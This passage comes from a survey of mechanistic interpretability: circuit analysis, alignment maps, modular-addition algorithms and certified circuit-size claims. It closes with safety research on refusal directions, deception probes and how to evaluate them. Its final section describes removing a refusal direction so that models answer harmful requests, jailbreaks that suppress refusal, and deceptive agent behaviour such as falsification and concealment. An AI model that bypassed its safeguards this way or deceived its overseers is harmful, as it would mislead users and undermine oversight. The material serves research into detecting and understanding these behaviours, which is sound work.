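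Wu and colleagues also thought the GPT-2 result was too weak to need explaining. The MLP patch changed the network's answer only 4.2 percent of the time, which they read as a failure to find any relevant structure. Makelov and colleagues had argued that circuits often spread a signal over several components, so a component that removes half of the lead matters even if it can't change the answer alone.

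The reply shows that the disconnected part can't settle the question by itself, but the comparison with the whole MLP block is harder to dismiss. The block may contain two signals that normally cancel, and the patch may move only one of them. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but think it unlikely, since they expect to find similar directions in almost every MLP block that lies between two communicating components. It would be strange if all of those blocks contained signals that happened to cancel.

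Tanyel and Ayvaz (*Whose Effect Is It?*, 2026) explain more generally how part of a state can have a larger effect than the whole. They prove that, to a first approximation, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole. If a learned direction shifts the output by 6 and the whole state shifts it by 2, the rest of the state must shift it by about −4. A training objective that rewards larger effects will favor such directions. When they changed only the objective, training DAS to match the effect the network itself produces, most of the excess effect disappeared.

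A larger effect is therefore not better evidence that a direction carries the feature. Even patching the residual-stream direction that Makelov and colleagues consider genuine had a larger effect than patching the whole state (140.7 percent compared with 123.6 percent). A direction that exceeds the whole state in this way isn't necessarily spurious, but researchers shouldn't attribute all of its effect to the network.

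### Maps that can match any algorithm

Distributed alignment search (DAS) is one way to set up an interchange intervention, which tests whether an activation behaves like a step in an algorithm. To find the activation that represents the step, researchers use an *alignment map*, a reversible function that rewrites the network's activations in new coordinates, some of which stand for the step. They swap those coordinates between two runs and convert the result back to the original coordinates. In standard DAS, the map is a rotation.

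If the map is unrestricted, passing this test is no evidence that a network implements a particular algorithm. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that for any network that solves a task and any algorithm for that task, some map matches the two. The proof assumes that the possible inputs are countable, that each layer preserves all information about the input, that every output is reachable from every layer, and that the network has enough neurons in the right order to hold the algorithm's steps. These assumptions are fairly realistic for language models.

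This works, roughly, because a complicated enough map can calculate the algorithm's next step itself if the hidden state preserves everything about the input. The map can then pick a hidden state that leads the network to output the required answer, so the network doesn't have to compute that step.

Sutter and colleagues showed that such maps can be learned in practice. They tested an algorithm that first works out the order of the names, using sentences like the one about Ruth and Omar. With a flexible map, the network's answers matched the algorithm's on 100 percent of held-out interventions, even in language models with random weights. Those models had learned nothing, so they couldn't have been following the algorithm.

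Restricting the map to linear functions, such as rotations, removes this problem. On the same task, linear maps came close to a perfect match only after the model was fully trained. But the restriction assumes that networks encode information linearly, so a negative result may only mean that the network encodes the step nonlinearly, as small networks sometimes do. As of 2025, researchers knew of no pretrained large language model that encodes a causal variable nonlinearly, according to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025). The linear assumption is therefore reasonable, though nobody has shown that it always holds.

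Linear maps can still mislead. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical network with one direction that distinguishes "man" from "woman" and another that makes the next verb singular or plural. If a linear map combines the two, patching from "The woman next to the counter" into "The man next to the counter" changes "is" to "are". The test would support an algorithm in which a person's gender determines whether the verb is plural, although the network never follows that rule on ordinary sentences.

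*Parasite Features* reports spurious features of this kind in experiments on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition, using linear maps slightly more flexible than rotations. The direction that controls the output is one the network normally uses, unlike the dormant pathway in the toy network, so a search for dormant pathways could miss it. The paper concludes that matching an algorithm under intervention is necessary but not sufficient for a feature to be genuine.

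### A circuit that works when its algorithm should fail

A description can also be wrong even though researchers have found the right components. Wang and colleagues described the circuit for sentences about Ruth and Omar as a three-step algorithm:

1. Find the names in the sentence.
2. Discard any name that occurs more than once.
3. Output the name that is left.

The repetition-detecting heads and the S-inhibition heads carry out the second step, and the name mover heads the third.

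Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested GPT-2 small on sentences that repeat both names, such as "After Ruth and Omar left the office, Ruth was tired. Omar sent a letter to". The algorithm discards both names, so it has nothing left to output. Yet when the choice is between the two names, the network gives the right one a probability of about 89 percent. They also tested sentences that mention the right name three times.

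The table shows the right name's lead, in logits. The expanded circuit has extra connections from the additional mentions of "Ruth".

| Times the right name occurs | Whole network | Original circuit | Expanded circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 3.48 | 3.12 | |
| Two | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.62 |
| Three | 1.23 | 3.17 | 0.97 |

The original circuit did better than the network it is supposed to explain. Nainani and colleagues traced this to the way researchers isolate a circuit, replacing every connection outside it with an average. The original circuit contained a connection to the repetition-detecting heads from the second "Omar" but none from the second "Ruth". The isolated circuit could therefore detect only that "Omar" was repeated, so the test setup ensured that it always suppressed the right word.

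The intact network has to process both repetitions, and one of its S-inhibition heads, 8.6, divides its attention about equally between the second "Ruth" and the second "Omar". When Nainani and colleagues searched for circuits on the new sentences, they found the same 26 heads and all 110 original connections, plus 10 connections for each additional "Ruth". With the added connections, the circuit no longer outperformed the network. They brought its lead slightly closer to the network's when the sentence mentioned "Ruth" twice, and much closer when it mentioned her three times.

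The list of heads held up well on new sentences, but the published algorithm did not, because it lacks a step for choosing between two repeated names. Wang and colleagues had tested the whole network on similar sentences and found that it did worse, but they had not tested the circuit on them. On sentences with only one repeated name, the circuit reproduces 89.5 percent of the network's lead, so those sentences don't reveal the missing step.

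How the network makes the choice is still unclear. Both the network and the expanded circuit do better when the right name comes first in the sentence. Head 2.2, which attends to the previous token, also responds more strongly to whichever name comes first. Nainani and colleagues suggest that the head helps decide which name to suppress, but they leave a full account to later work.

### Predictions that separate rival accounts

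Joshi and colleagues point out that evidence usually narrows the possible explanations to several that existing tests can't distinguish. More tests of the same kind won't separate them. Strong evidence for a component's role comes from testing a new input on which the remaining explanations predict different results. For example, the copy-suppression account correctly predicted that head 10.7 would oppose induction on random tokens.

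The sentences with two repeated names rule out the simple algorithm, but they leave at least two others. The network might discard the name of the person who is giving something, or it might discard the name mentioned most recently. In all of the example sentences above, both rules discard "Omar" and correctly leave "Ruth". (Neither explains why the network does better when the right name comes first, so the full answer is probably more complicated.)

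A sentence such as "After Ruth and Omar left the office, Omar, who had driven Ruth home, sent a letter to" would distinguish the two rules. The first rule still gives "Ruth", but the second gives "Omar". The two accounts also predict different behavior inside the network. S-inhibition heads 7.3 and 7.9 attend mainly to the second "Omar" when both names are repeated. If they pick out the giver, they should still attend mainly to the second "Omar" here. If they pick out the most recent name, they should switch to the second "Ruth", and patching their output from this sentence into one of the earlier ones should make the network less likely to answer "Ruth".

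## Can networks that behave alike work differently, and what does it take to tell?

Two networks can give the same answers but compute them in different ways. Comparing their answers on a test set can't reveal the difference. Researchers first studied this in networks small enough that they could work out the whole computation. More recently they have studied it in language models, where they can measure how many attention heads contribute to an answer but usually can't recover the full algorithm.

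### The clock and the pizza

The best-known example is modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as they do on a 12-hour clock, where 10 + 3 = 1. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to do this with 59 numbers instead of 12. Many of the networks learned to represent the numbers as points on a circle, from which they could find the sum in two ways.

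The *clock algorithm*, which earlier research had found in a similar network, adds angles. On a 12-hour face, 10 is at 300 degrees and 3 is at 90. The total is 390 degrees, which is 30 degrees past a full turn, the position of 1.

The *pizza algorithm* finds the point halfway between the two numbers, which is inside the circle. The midpoints of all pairs with the same sum lie on one line through the center. For a sum of 1, the line runs from 15 to 195 degrees. The midpoint of 12 and 1 is on this line near the rim, while the midpoints of 10 and 3 and of 9 and 4 are on opposite sides of the center, close to it. The network only has to find which line the midpoint is closest to, that is, which pair of opposite pizza slices it is in.

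This method fails for numbers directly opposite each other on a circle. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the center, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the sums are 8 and 10. The networks compensate by using several circles with the numbers in different orders, so two numbers that are opposite each other on one circle usually aren't on the next.

The two algorithms give a candidate answer c different logits:

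clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

Here w is the angle between consecutive numbers. For the right answer, the factor containing c equals 1. The clock algorithm therefore gives every right answer the same logit, while the pizza algorithm gives a lower logit when the two numbers being added are far apart on the circle. On the 12-hour face, the pizza logit is 0.97 for 12 + 1 but 0.26 for 10 + 3.

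Zhong and colleagues compared a network with ordinary attention to one whose attention was fixed to be uniform. The clock algorithm has to multiply the two numbers' coordinates, which attention makes possible. The pizza algorithm needs only absolute values, which ordinary neurons can compute easily. Both networks were fully accurate, but they gave very different results on three tests:

| Test | Uniform attention | Ordinary attention |
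|---|---|---|
| Similarity of the output's response to small changes in either number (near 100% for pizza) | 99.4% | 33.4% |
| How little the right answer's logit depends on a − b (0 to 1, low for pizza) | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy with only three circles left | 91.4% | 100% |

They also kept only one circle in the uniform-attention network and compared its logits with the two formulas. The pizza formula explained 99 percent of the variation, but the clock formula still explained 75 percent. A formula can therefore fit most of a network's output and still describe the wrong algorithm.

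The second test in the table uses only the network's outputs, so someone who could see the logits, and not just the top answer, could have noticed that the networks differed. Whether the networks behave alike therefore depends on what counts as observable, as with Bucciarelli's programs.

When Zhong and colleagues gradually increased the strength of attention, the networks switched fairly sharply from pizza to clock, with some apparent hybrids in between. Only 34 percent of the one-layer networks arranged the numbers in circles. The others used lines or more complicated curves, which the researchers left for later work.

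### One algorithm or two?

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja et al., 2025) argues that the clock and pizza circuits differ in detail but are two versions of one method rather than different algorithms. The method resembles the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders. If a number below 35 leaves 2 when divided by 5 and 4 when divided by 7, it must be 32. Each circle in a network similarly narrows the answer to a group of candidates, and several circles together leave only one. The match is approximate because the modulus, 59, is prime and the groups don't have sharp boundaries.

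Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, went further and argued that the clock circuit doesn't arise in ordinary training. They plotted the inputs to groups of neurons in a clock network that Zhong and colleagues had published. The points formed a disc, as in the pizza network, and two dimensions captured more than 99 percent of the variation. The neurons also responded most strongly when the two numbers were close together, which was supposed to be a sign of the pizza algorithm. Hundreds of newly trained networks showed nearly the same pattern, whichever kind of attention they used.

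This is good evidence that the two kinds of network share an important stage. It doesn't show that everything before and after that stage is the same, and Zhong and colleagues' measures did clearly separate their two networks. Part of the disagreement is about how much detail an algorithm includes. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) proposes a general rule that two interpretations are equivalent if the whole families of circuits that could implement them are equivalent. A claim that two networks "work differently" therefore needs to specify the level of description.

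### Two systems with identical behavior

In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) avoid this ambiguity by choosing measurable properties of a mechanism and asking what experiments could establish them. They begin with two tiny systems that no input-output test of a particular kind can tell apart.

The first system is a loop of four units that can be on or off. At each step, each unit turns on if an odd number of the other three are on, with occasional errors. The second is a chain in which each unit copies the one before it, also with errors. In both, the experimenter sets unit 1 and reads an output two steps later, from unit 1 in the loop and unit 3 in the chain.

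In the chain, each copy is right 69.7 percent of the time. The output matches the input if both copies are right or both are wrong, which happens 0.697² + 0.303², or 57.8 percent, of the time. In the loop, the starting state of each of the other three units reaches the output by two routes, which cancel out. The input reaches it by three routes, so two cancel and one remains. He and colleagues chose the error rates so that the output again matches the input 57.8 percent of the time, whatever the other units' starting states.

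The mechanisms still differ. One measure of the difference is *integrated information*, which is roughly how much of a system's influence on its own past and future states disappears when someone cuts it in the least damaging way. The loop has 0.28 bits. The chain has none, because nothing feeds into its first unit and cutting that unit's inputs therefore changes nothing. (Integrated information theory identifies this quantity with consciousness. He and colleagues take no position on the theory and use the quantity as a hard case for measurement.)

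A million trials of this input-output test would provide no evidence about which system is which. But if an experimenter also records one interior unit after the first step, about 17 trials are enough for odds of 20 to 1, even with a sensor that is wrong 10 percent of the time. Recording all four units reduces this to about four trials.

The two systems behave identically only at this delay, so reading the output after one step or three would also distinguish them. He and colleagues prove that, for any single delay, every recurrent network of this type has a feed-forward counterpart with the same behavior, but they don't claim that one counterpart matches it at every delay. A fixed test protocol can therefore miss the difference between two such networks, though other behavioral tests may still reveal it.

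Recording only some of a network's internal units can also fail to show how it works. In a similar network of five units, two of them unrecorded, recordings of any length reveal only the product of the unrecorded units' fidelities (on a scale from 0 for pure noise to 1 for perfect). Fidelities of 0.8 and 0.4 would produce the same recordings as 0.64 and 0.5. Setting one of the unrecorded units by hand, once, is enough to tell the two cases apart.

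### Equal accuracy, different circuit sizes

For trained networks, He and colleagues measured circuit size. They ran interchange interventions on sets of components, replacing their activations with those from a second input that had a different answer, and counted a success whenever the network switched to that answer. Circuit size is the number of components in the smallest set whose success rate exceeds a threshold, such as 90 percent.

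Thirty small recurrent networks learned to track whether a sequence of bits had contained an odd number of ones, and all were 100 percent accurate. At the 90 percent threshold, the circuit had two hidden units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one.

They then tested GPT-2 small and five newer models of the same architecture on sentences like the one about Ruth and Omar. The five newer models differed from one another only in their random seed. In each model, they swapped head outputs at the last token for every subset of the 14 most influential heads, and for every single head and every pair of heads in the whole model.

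| Model | Accuracy | Success of best head | Of best pair | Of best three | Size at 90% | Size at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 99.6% | 7.2% | 46.6% | 90.5% | 3 | 4 |
| Seed 21 | 99.2% | 42.3% | 96.3% | 99.7% | 2 | 2 |
| Seed 49 | 98.9% | 37.5% | 90.7% | 99.2% | 2 | 3 |
| Seed 81 | 99.7% | 47.7% | 97.5% | 99.9% | 2 | 2 |
| Seed 343 | 99.5% | 31.4% | 90.5% | 99.0% | 2 | 3 |
| Seed 777 | 99.8% | 29.0% | 95.6% | 99.7% | 2 | 2 |

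GPT-2 small seems to spread the information more widely than the other five models, since its best pair succeeds less than half the time and the best pair in each of the others succeeds more than 90 percent of the time. But OpenAI trained GPT-2 small separately, and the other five scale their attention differently, so chance alone may not explain the difference.

The differences among the five seeds are less impressive. All of them have a circuit size of two at the 90 percent threshold. At 95 percent some need three, but only because that threshold separates a best pair that succeeds 90.7 percent of the time from one that succeeds 95.6 percent of the time. The size can change even within one model. Over the second half of training, the best pair in the seed 21 model fell from 95.8 percent to 93.7 and then rose to 96.3, so the circuit size at 95 percent went from two to three and back to two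 while the model's accuracy hardly changed. He and colleagues describe such thresholds as edges, and warn that any quantity computed by selecting a circuit and then measuring a property of it will have them.

These circuits are also much smaller than the 26 heads that Wang and colleagues identified in GPT-2 small, but the two results are compatible. The three heads in He and colleagues' smallest set are all S-inhibition heads, which steer attention away from the repeated name, and the rest of the network still runs and uses their output. Intervening at the last token also leaves out the heads that detected the repetition earlier in the sentence.

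### The minimum cost of a claim

How many interventions does it take to establish such a claim? He and colleagues' answer depends on how easily one could mistake a false case for the true one. For any claim about a mechanism, they consider all the mechanisms for which it would be false and find the one that is hardest to distinguish from the real one. The *information distance*, D*, is the average evidence per trial against that closest rival, in nats, when the experimenter divides the trials among the available interventions in the best way. If α is the acceptable probability of asserting a false claim, then

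average number of trials ≥ ln(1/α) / D*

for any procedure that is sure to confirm the true claim eventually. If D* is zero, as for the loop and the chain when only the output is visible, no number of trials is enough. He and colleagues also prove that an experimenter who starts with no knowledge of the mechanism can get close to this minimum when α is very small.

For the claim that some set of at most k components succeeds more than a share τ of the time, the distance has a simple form. If the best such set succeeds with probability μ,

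D* = μ ln(μ/τ) + (1 − μ) ln((1 − μ)/(1 − τ))

Suppose the threshold is 90 percent, the best set succeeds 94 percent of the time, and we accept a 5 percent risk of error. Then D* is 0.94 × ln(0.94/0.90) + 0.06 × ln(0.06/0.10), or 0.0102. Since ln(20) is about 3.00, the minimum is roughly 293 interventions. If the best set succeeds only 91 percent of the time, D* falls to 0.00057 and the minimum rises to about 5,230. The gap between the success rate and the threshold is then one-quarter as large, and the minimum is about 18 times as large, close to the factor of 16 expected if the minimum grows with the inverse square of the gap. In one of the recurrent networks, He and colleagues' recommended procedure took a median of 1,280 interventions for the larger gap and 22,500 for the smaller one, a little over four times the minimum in both cases.

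### One witness or every rival

Showing that "it takes three heads" requires more evidence than showing that "three heads are enough." The second statement is an *existential* claim, which is true if at least one set of three heads passes the threshold, so finding one such set, called a *witness*, proves it. "It takes three heads" adds the *universal* claim that no smaller set passes, so the experimenter also has to rule out every individual head and every pair.

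He and colleagues measured both quantities in instruction-tuned language models. The table shows the number of interventions for one task, recalling a country's capital, at the 90 percent threshold. All three models were at least 99.9 percent accurate.

| Model | Some set of this size suffices | No single head suffices | No pair suffices | Circuit size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 100 (three heads) | 800 | 114,148 | 3 |
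| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 132 (two heads) | 800 | | 2 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 100 (three heads) | 1,152 | 331,456 | 3 |

Most of the work of testing the universal claim comes from the number of rival pairs. Qwen2.5 3B has 576 heads and therefore 165,600 pairs, but nearly all of them are easy to eliminate. A pair that succeeds at least 90 percent of the time has at most a 1 percent chance of failing twice in a row, so two straight failures are enough to dismiss it. Testing this many pairs doesn't increase the risk of accepting a false claim, because if the claim is false, some pair suffices, and the experimenter would have to dismiss that particular pair to make the error.

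An existential claim has the opposite problem, because a search through many candidates will probably find one that looks good by luck. Some of the models had up to 10²⁶ possible sets. He and colleagues let the search propose candidates by any method, but they count evidence about a candidate only from interventions made after the search proposes it. They also give each candidate a weight, starting with 1/2 for the first and 1/6 for the second. At a 5 percent risk of error, the weighted evidence must reach odds of 20 to 1, so the first candidate needs 40 to 1 on its own and the second needs 120 to 1. The amount of evidence needed therefore depends on how early the search proposes a good candidate, not on how many sets exist.

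### Testing claims registered in advance

He and colleagues applied this method to 16 combinations of model and task, drawn from seven models with 0.36 to 7.6 billion parameters and three tasks. They searched for promising sets of heads, estimated the sets' success rates in a pilot, and wrote down each claim with how much testing they expected it to need. They then ran the test on newly drawn prompts.

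They confirmed 220 of 223 claims that some set of a given size suffices, using between 32 and 45,329 interventions for each. For 89 percent of the confirmed claims, the number of interventions was within the range they had predicted. All 220 sets also passed their thresholds on a separate sample. The three unconfirmed claims all involved a 98 percent threshold in the smallest model, where the leading sets succeeded 98.0 to 98.1 percent of the time and 200,000 interventions were not enough to determine whether they met the threshold. In six of the 16 combinations, the two kinds of claim together determined the exact circuit size at the 90 percent threshold.

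He and colleagues registered only claims that the pilot had already indicated were true, so a high success rate was likely. The result of 220 out of 223 shows that the method can confirm true claims with a predictable amount of effort, but it doesn't estimate how often circuit claims are true. The 5 percent limit on error applies to each claim separately, so an exact size that rests on three claims could be wrong up to 15 percent of the time.

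A more common practice is to run the circuit on a batch of prompts and report the score. He and colleagues tested this on claims about the six GPT-2 models that were false by half a percentage point. Judging the claims by the score gave the wrong verdict 38 percent of the time with 100 prompts and 16 percent of the time with 2,000. Sampling error alone can produce an error rate as high as the one for 100 prompts, since a circuit that works on 89.5 percent of all prompts will succeed on more than 90 out of 100 about 39 percent of the time. Their procedure asserted none of the false claims in 3,600 tests. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) also warns that scores from a fixed sample can mislead when researchers scan many candidates and revise their hypotheses as they go, and it proposes error bounds that remain valid whenever they stop.

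Half a percentage point is a demanding standard, and many researchers wouldn't care whether a circuit works 89.5 or 90.5 percent of the time. The error matters most when a paper uses the score to make a yes-or-no claim or to get a count of heads, as in the comparison of the five seeds.

### Sufficient for what?

Each of these guarantees concerns causal sufficiency under particular conditions. It covers only attention heads at the last token, so a smaller set of neurons, or of heads acting earlier in the prompt, might also be sufficient. It also covers only prompts built from the researchers' own templates, including 12 for the sentences with two names. It doesn't cover sentences that repeat both names, like those that exposed the gap in Wang and colleagues' algorithm. The test for success is lenient, because the model only has to rank the second prompt's answer above the first's. On multiple-choice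 questions, SmolLM2 1.7B ranked the right answer above the alternative 98.3 percent of the time, but the right answer was its most likely next token on only 7 percent of prompts.

Circuit size doesn't identify the algorithm either. Two networks could each need three heads but use them differently, or one could need two heads and the other three to carry out the same steps. Bayat Makou and colleagues found interchangeable circuits with different connections. They also cite evidence that a single name mover head can carry entirely different internal signals in different sentence templates while keeping its role.

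In principle, He and colleagues' theory also applies to claims about algorithms, such as the claim that a network uses the clock algorithm. But D* depends on the closest mechanism that would make the claim false, so using the theory requires defining the full range of rival mechanisms. This is easy for circuit size, because the claim is false exactly when every set of the given size or smaller falls at or below the threshold. It is harder for the clock algorithm. The known rivals include the pizza algorithm, the hybrids, and the networks without circles that nobody has fully analyzed, and researchers still disagree about whether the pizza algorithm counts as a rival.

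## What has been shown about the mechanisms that safety research reports?

Safety researchers have reported mechanisms that language models use to refuse harmful requests, deceive people and recognize when they are being tested, but none has yet been verified. The evidence is strongest for refusal, because changing a single direction in a model's activations can eliminate nearly all refusals or cause them on almost any request. Suppressing features associated with being tested also changes behavior, but only in some tests and usually by a few percentage points. For deception, researchers have mainly found signatures of it, and they may lack the labeled examples needed to check them.

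### Refusal and a single direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 openly available chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. In each model they found one direction in the residual stream that controlled refusal. Removing it made the model answer harmful requests that it would normally refuse, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones. When they added Gemma 7B's direction and asked for three health benefits of yoga, the model declined on the grounds that yoga can be dangerous.

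On this evidence, the direction is necessary for refusal and sufficient, at least in the weak sense. Removing it left most other abilities intact, so the intervention did not simply break the models. Llama-3 70B's scores on tests of general knowledge, science and math changed by at most 0.4 points. Its score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether answers are truthful, fell by 2.3 points, and other models' scores on it also fell. Arditi and colleagues point out that TruthfulQA includes questions about misinformation and stereotypes, which are close to the topics that models refuse.

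At least one model had another safeguard besides the direction. With the direction removed, Llama-2 70B complied with 62.9 percent of the harmful requests on one benchmark when it had no system prompt, but with only 4.4 percent when it had its default system prompt, a set of standing instructions that includes safety guidelines. The altered model could no longer represent the direction, so the prompt must have worked through something else. Qwen 7B complied about as often with its system prompt as without it. The wording of the prompts did not fully explain this difference between the model families.

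### Is one direction enough?

Models also decline requests for reasons other than harm. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, compared 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of harmful requests, requests beyond the model's abilities and questions too incomplete to answer. In Gemma 2 9B, each kind had its own direction. The cosine similarity between two directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular.

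Adding any of the 11 directions had nearly the same effect. The model's refusals of harmful and benign requests rose together. The directions differed mainly in how the model refused, for example by citing a policy, asking for missing information or changing the subject.

Partial overlap between the directions could explain much of this. If two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.5, moving the activations 10 units along one also moves them 5 units along the other. Moving them far enough along any of the 11 could therefore activate whatever the directions share. Joad and colleagues found a shared part when they broke the activations down into learned features. Some features were active across many kinds of refusal, while others were specific to a topic or style.

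Removing the direction for harmful requests gave less uniform results. Refusals on safety grounds fell sharply, but the model still declined roughly 30 to 50 percent of requests that were incomplete, unanswerable or beyond its abilities. Removing a direction that combined all 11 kinds suppressed refusal more broadly. Joad and colleagues say they meant these interventions to test whether the directions are relevant, not to establish that they mediate refusal.

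The direction isn't unique even for harmful requests. According to *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, Wollschläger and colleagues found families of directions that can each control refusal. This resembles the circuits for the sentences about Ruth and Omar, where several sets of connections could each produce the right name. The evidence supports the claim that one direction is enough to control refusal, but not that refusal depends on only one direction.

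### The 2026 audit

He and colleagues tested refusal with the method they had used to certify claims about circuits. Their main claim was that a model has some direction whose removal prevents refusals on more than 90 percent of harmful requests. They needed only 120 to 200 trials to confirm this in the five models that normally refuse most such requests. They also confirmed that adding some direction makes each model refuse more than 90 percent of harmless requests. They then measured the effects on 572 harmful and 1,000 harmless requests.

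| Model | Harmful requests refused: intact | Direction removed | Harmless requests refused: intact | Direction added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 64.7% | 1.4% | 7.5% | 94.5% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 90.6% | 0.2% | 6.9% | 97.9% |
| Granite 3.1 2B | 80.8% | 0.5% | 0.9% | 98.0% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 84.3% | 0.0% | 1.8% | 99.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 71.3% | 0.2% | 0.8% | 99.8% |

These are very large effects, and He and colleagues registered the claims before testing them. But their conclusion that refusals "depend on one direction" goes beyond what they registered. They certified that at least one direction works, which would also be true if a hundred did. They also certified removal and addition separately, each for its own best direction, so the audit does not establish that the same direction is both necessary and sufficient.

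The audit measured refusal crudely, by checking whether a response's first 12 tokens contained a phrase such as "I cannot". A model that produced nonsense, or a useless answer without such a phrase, would count as no longer refusing. Arditi and colleagues also checked whether the answers were harmful and whether the models kept their other abilities, which makes this explanation for the loss of refusal less likely, but they tested different models.

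Two further models, SmolLM2 360M and SmolLM2 1.7B, are exceptions. Initially, the 360M model refused only 6.1 percent of harmful requests and the 1.7B model refused 47.9 percent. Removing a direction eliminated these refusals as well, but none of the candidate directions made either model refuse even half of the harmless requests. Some models may have no single direction that induces refusal, or He and colleagues' set of candidates may have missed it.

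### Recognizing harm and deciding to refuse

These refusal rates don't show how a model recognizes harm. The direction could represent the judgment that a request is harmful, the decision to decline it, or something in between. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge they don't know what it means. They call it the "refusal direction" because of its effect, and suggest it might represent "harm" or "danger".

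There is some evidence that models represent harm and refusal separately. *Minionese* describes an experiment by Zhao and colleagues (2025), who found one direction for harmfulness and another for refusal, at different points in the prompt. Some jailbreaks suppressed the refusal while the model still represented the request as harmful.

*Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) explains that a jailbreak could damage a model's representation of harm, or leave it intact and stop the model from acting on it. Both produce the same drop in refusals, but they would need different repairs. Damage to the representation would call for more or better safety training data, while a failure to act on it would call for repairing the link to refusal. The researchers tried to tell the two apart with a probe but withdrew the attempt because they had only correlational evidence that the probe measured what they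 wanted.

*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) provides more direct evidence. In GPT-OSS, the directions for harm and refusal were close to perpendicular, with a cosine similarity of 0.16. Pushing Qwen2.5 14B along its harm direction reversed 33 percent of its judgments, so that direction has a causal effect. In Llama 3.1 8B, the same experiment at first reversed 23 percent of judgments, but it reversed none when the strength of the push was matched to that of a random direction.

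Models may also differ in what their refusals depend on. In a comparison of four models, refusal seemed to depend on harm in two, although there was causal evidence for only one of them, OLMo. In the third, refusal depended on broader moral content, and the result for the fourth was unclear. An account of how one model recognizes harm may therefore not apply to others.

Arditi and colleagues came closest to tracing the steps from a harmful request to a refusal. They studied a jailbreak of Qwen 1.8B in which a string of odd text, added to the end of a harmful request, strongly suppressed the refusal direction. The eight attention heads that normally contributed most to that direction shifted their attention from the request to the added text. This suggests that the heads read the harmful request and write to the refusal direction. But the study analyzed only one string in one model, and it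 only observed the heads. To verify the mechanism, researchers would also have to intervene on the heads' attention and show that refusal changes as predicted.

### How well do deception probes work?

A model that deceives people skillfully may show no sign of it in its answers, so researchers have looked for signs in its activations, usually by training a linear probe to tell honest responses from deceptive ones. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained such probes in 2025 and tested them on role-playing scenarios and a simulated trading firm. Several other groups have tried the approach in other settings.

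Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025), in *Caught in the Act*, trained probes on arguments that Llama and Qwen models wrote about factual questions, some of which defended plausible but wrong answers. The probes did no better than chance in models with 1.5 billion parameters. They were right 70 to 80 percent of the time in models with more than 7 billion parameters, and more than 90 percent of the time in versions of those models trained for reasoning.

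A probe with 90 percent accuracy would still produce mostly false alarms if deception is rare. Suppose that 10 of 10,000 responses are deceptive and the probe classifies 90 percent of each kind correctly. It would flag 9 deceptive responses and 999 honest ones, so fewer than one in a hundred flagged responses would be deceptive.

Boxo and colleagues also found many separate directions that encode the difference between deceptive and honest arguments, from about 20 in one model to nearly 100 in others. Deceptive arguments may differ from honest ones in many incidental ways, such as wording or apparent confidence, and a probe could use any of them. Decoding the difference doesn't show that the model uses any of these directions to deceive.

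*AgentDecept* (2026) reports detection rates at fixed false-alarm rates for three kinds of deception by models that carry out tasks with software tools: falsification, concealment and equivocation. The probe for falsification had a near-perfect AUROC of 0.979. It caught 56.8 percent of cases at a false-alarm rate of 2 percent, but only 18.9 percent at 1 percent. For all three kinds together, the AUROC was 0.943 and the detection rate at 2 percent false alarms was 35.9 percent.

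These false-alarm rates may also understate the problem in practice, because they are per neutral turn, while the detection rates are per task, and a task can have many turns. If each of 20 honest turns has an independent 2 percent chance of triggering an alarm, and a single alarm is enough to flag the task, the probe will flag about a third of honest tasks.

The probe transferred between models in one sense. The agents were Gemini models, but the activations came from GLM-4.7-Flash, another company's model, as it processed a replay of the agents' actions. This could be useful for monitoring a model whose internals are inaccessible. But the probe detected how GLM-4.7-Flash represents the agents' behavior and can't have detected Gemini's intentions directly, so it is no evidence of a deception mechanism inside the agents.

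### Are the labeled examples really deceptive?

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that nobody can yet tell how well deception detectors would work on strategic deception, which they consider the most dangerous kind. In strategic deception, a model tries to create a false belief to achieve something. Testing a detector for this requires examples that researchers can confidently label as strategic deception or as honest, and they think such examples are lacking.

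Some deceptive behavior resembles a reflex. An opossum that plays dead misleads a predator without considering what the predator believes, whereas a poker player bluffs because of what an opponent will think. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice is probably more like the opossum. To find out, researchers would have to change what the audience seems to believe and see whether the model's behavior changes.

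In other examples, the model may only be role-playing. In one prompt from MASK, an honesty benchmark, the model is given the role of a secret service agent, and the president asks whether a facility is secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a false assurance, but it also described its own posture and steady voice, as though it were writing a novel. Smith and colleagues asked several models whether they would expect such prompts in real use. The larger and newer models mostly called them implausible, and when asked who had probably written them, Gemini often guessed an AI safety researcher. Smith and colleagues admit that asking the question may itself have made the models more likely to give these answers.

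They have the same doubt about the simulated trading firm that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used. The model plays a trading bot with an elaborate persona, receives an illegal tip, and later has to tell its boss whether it had inside information. It might lie to the boss without intending to mislead the person who wrote the prompt.

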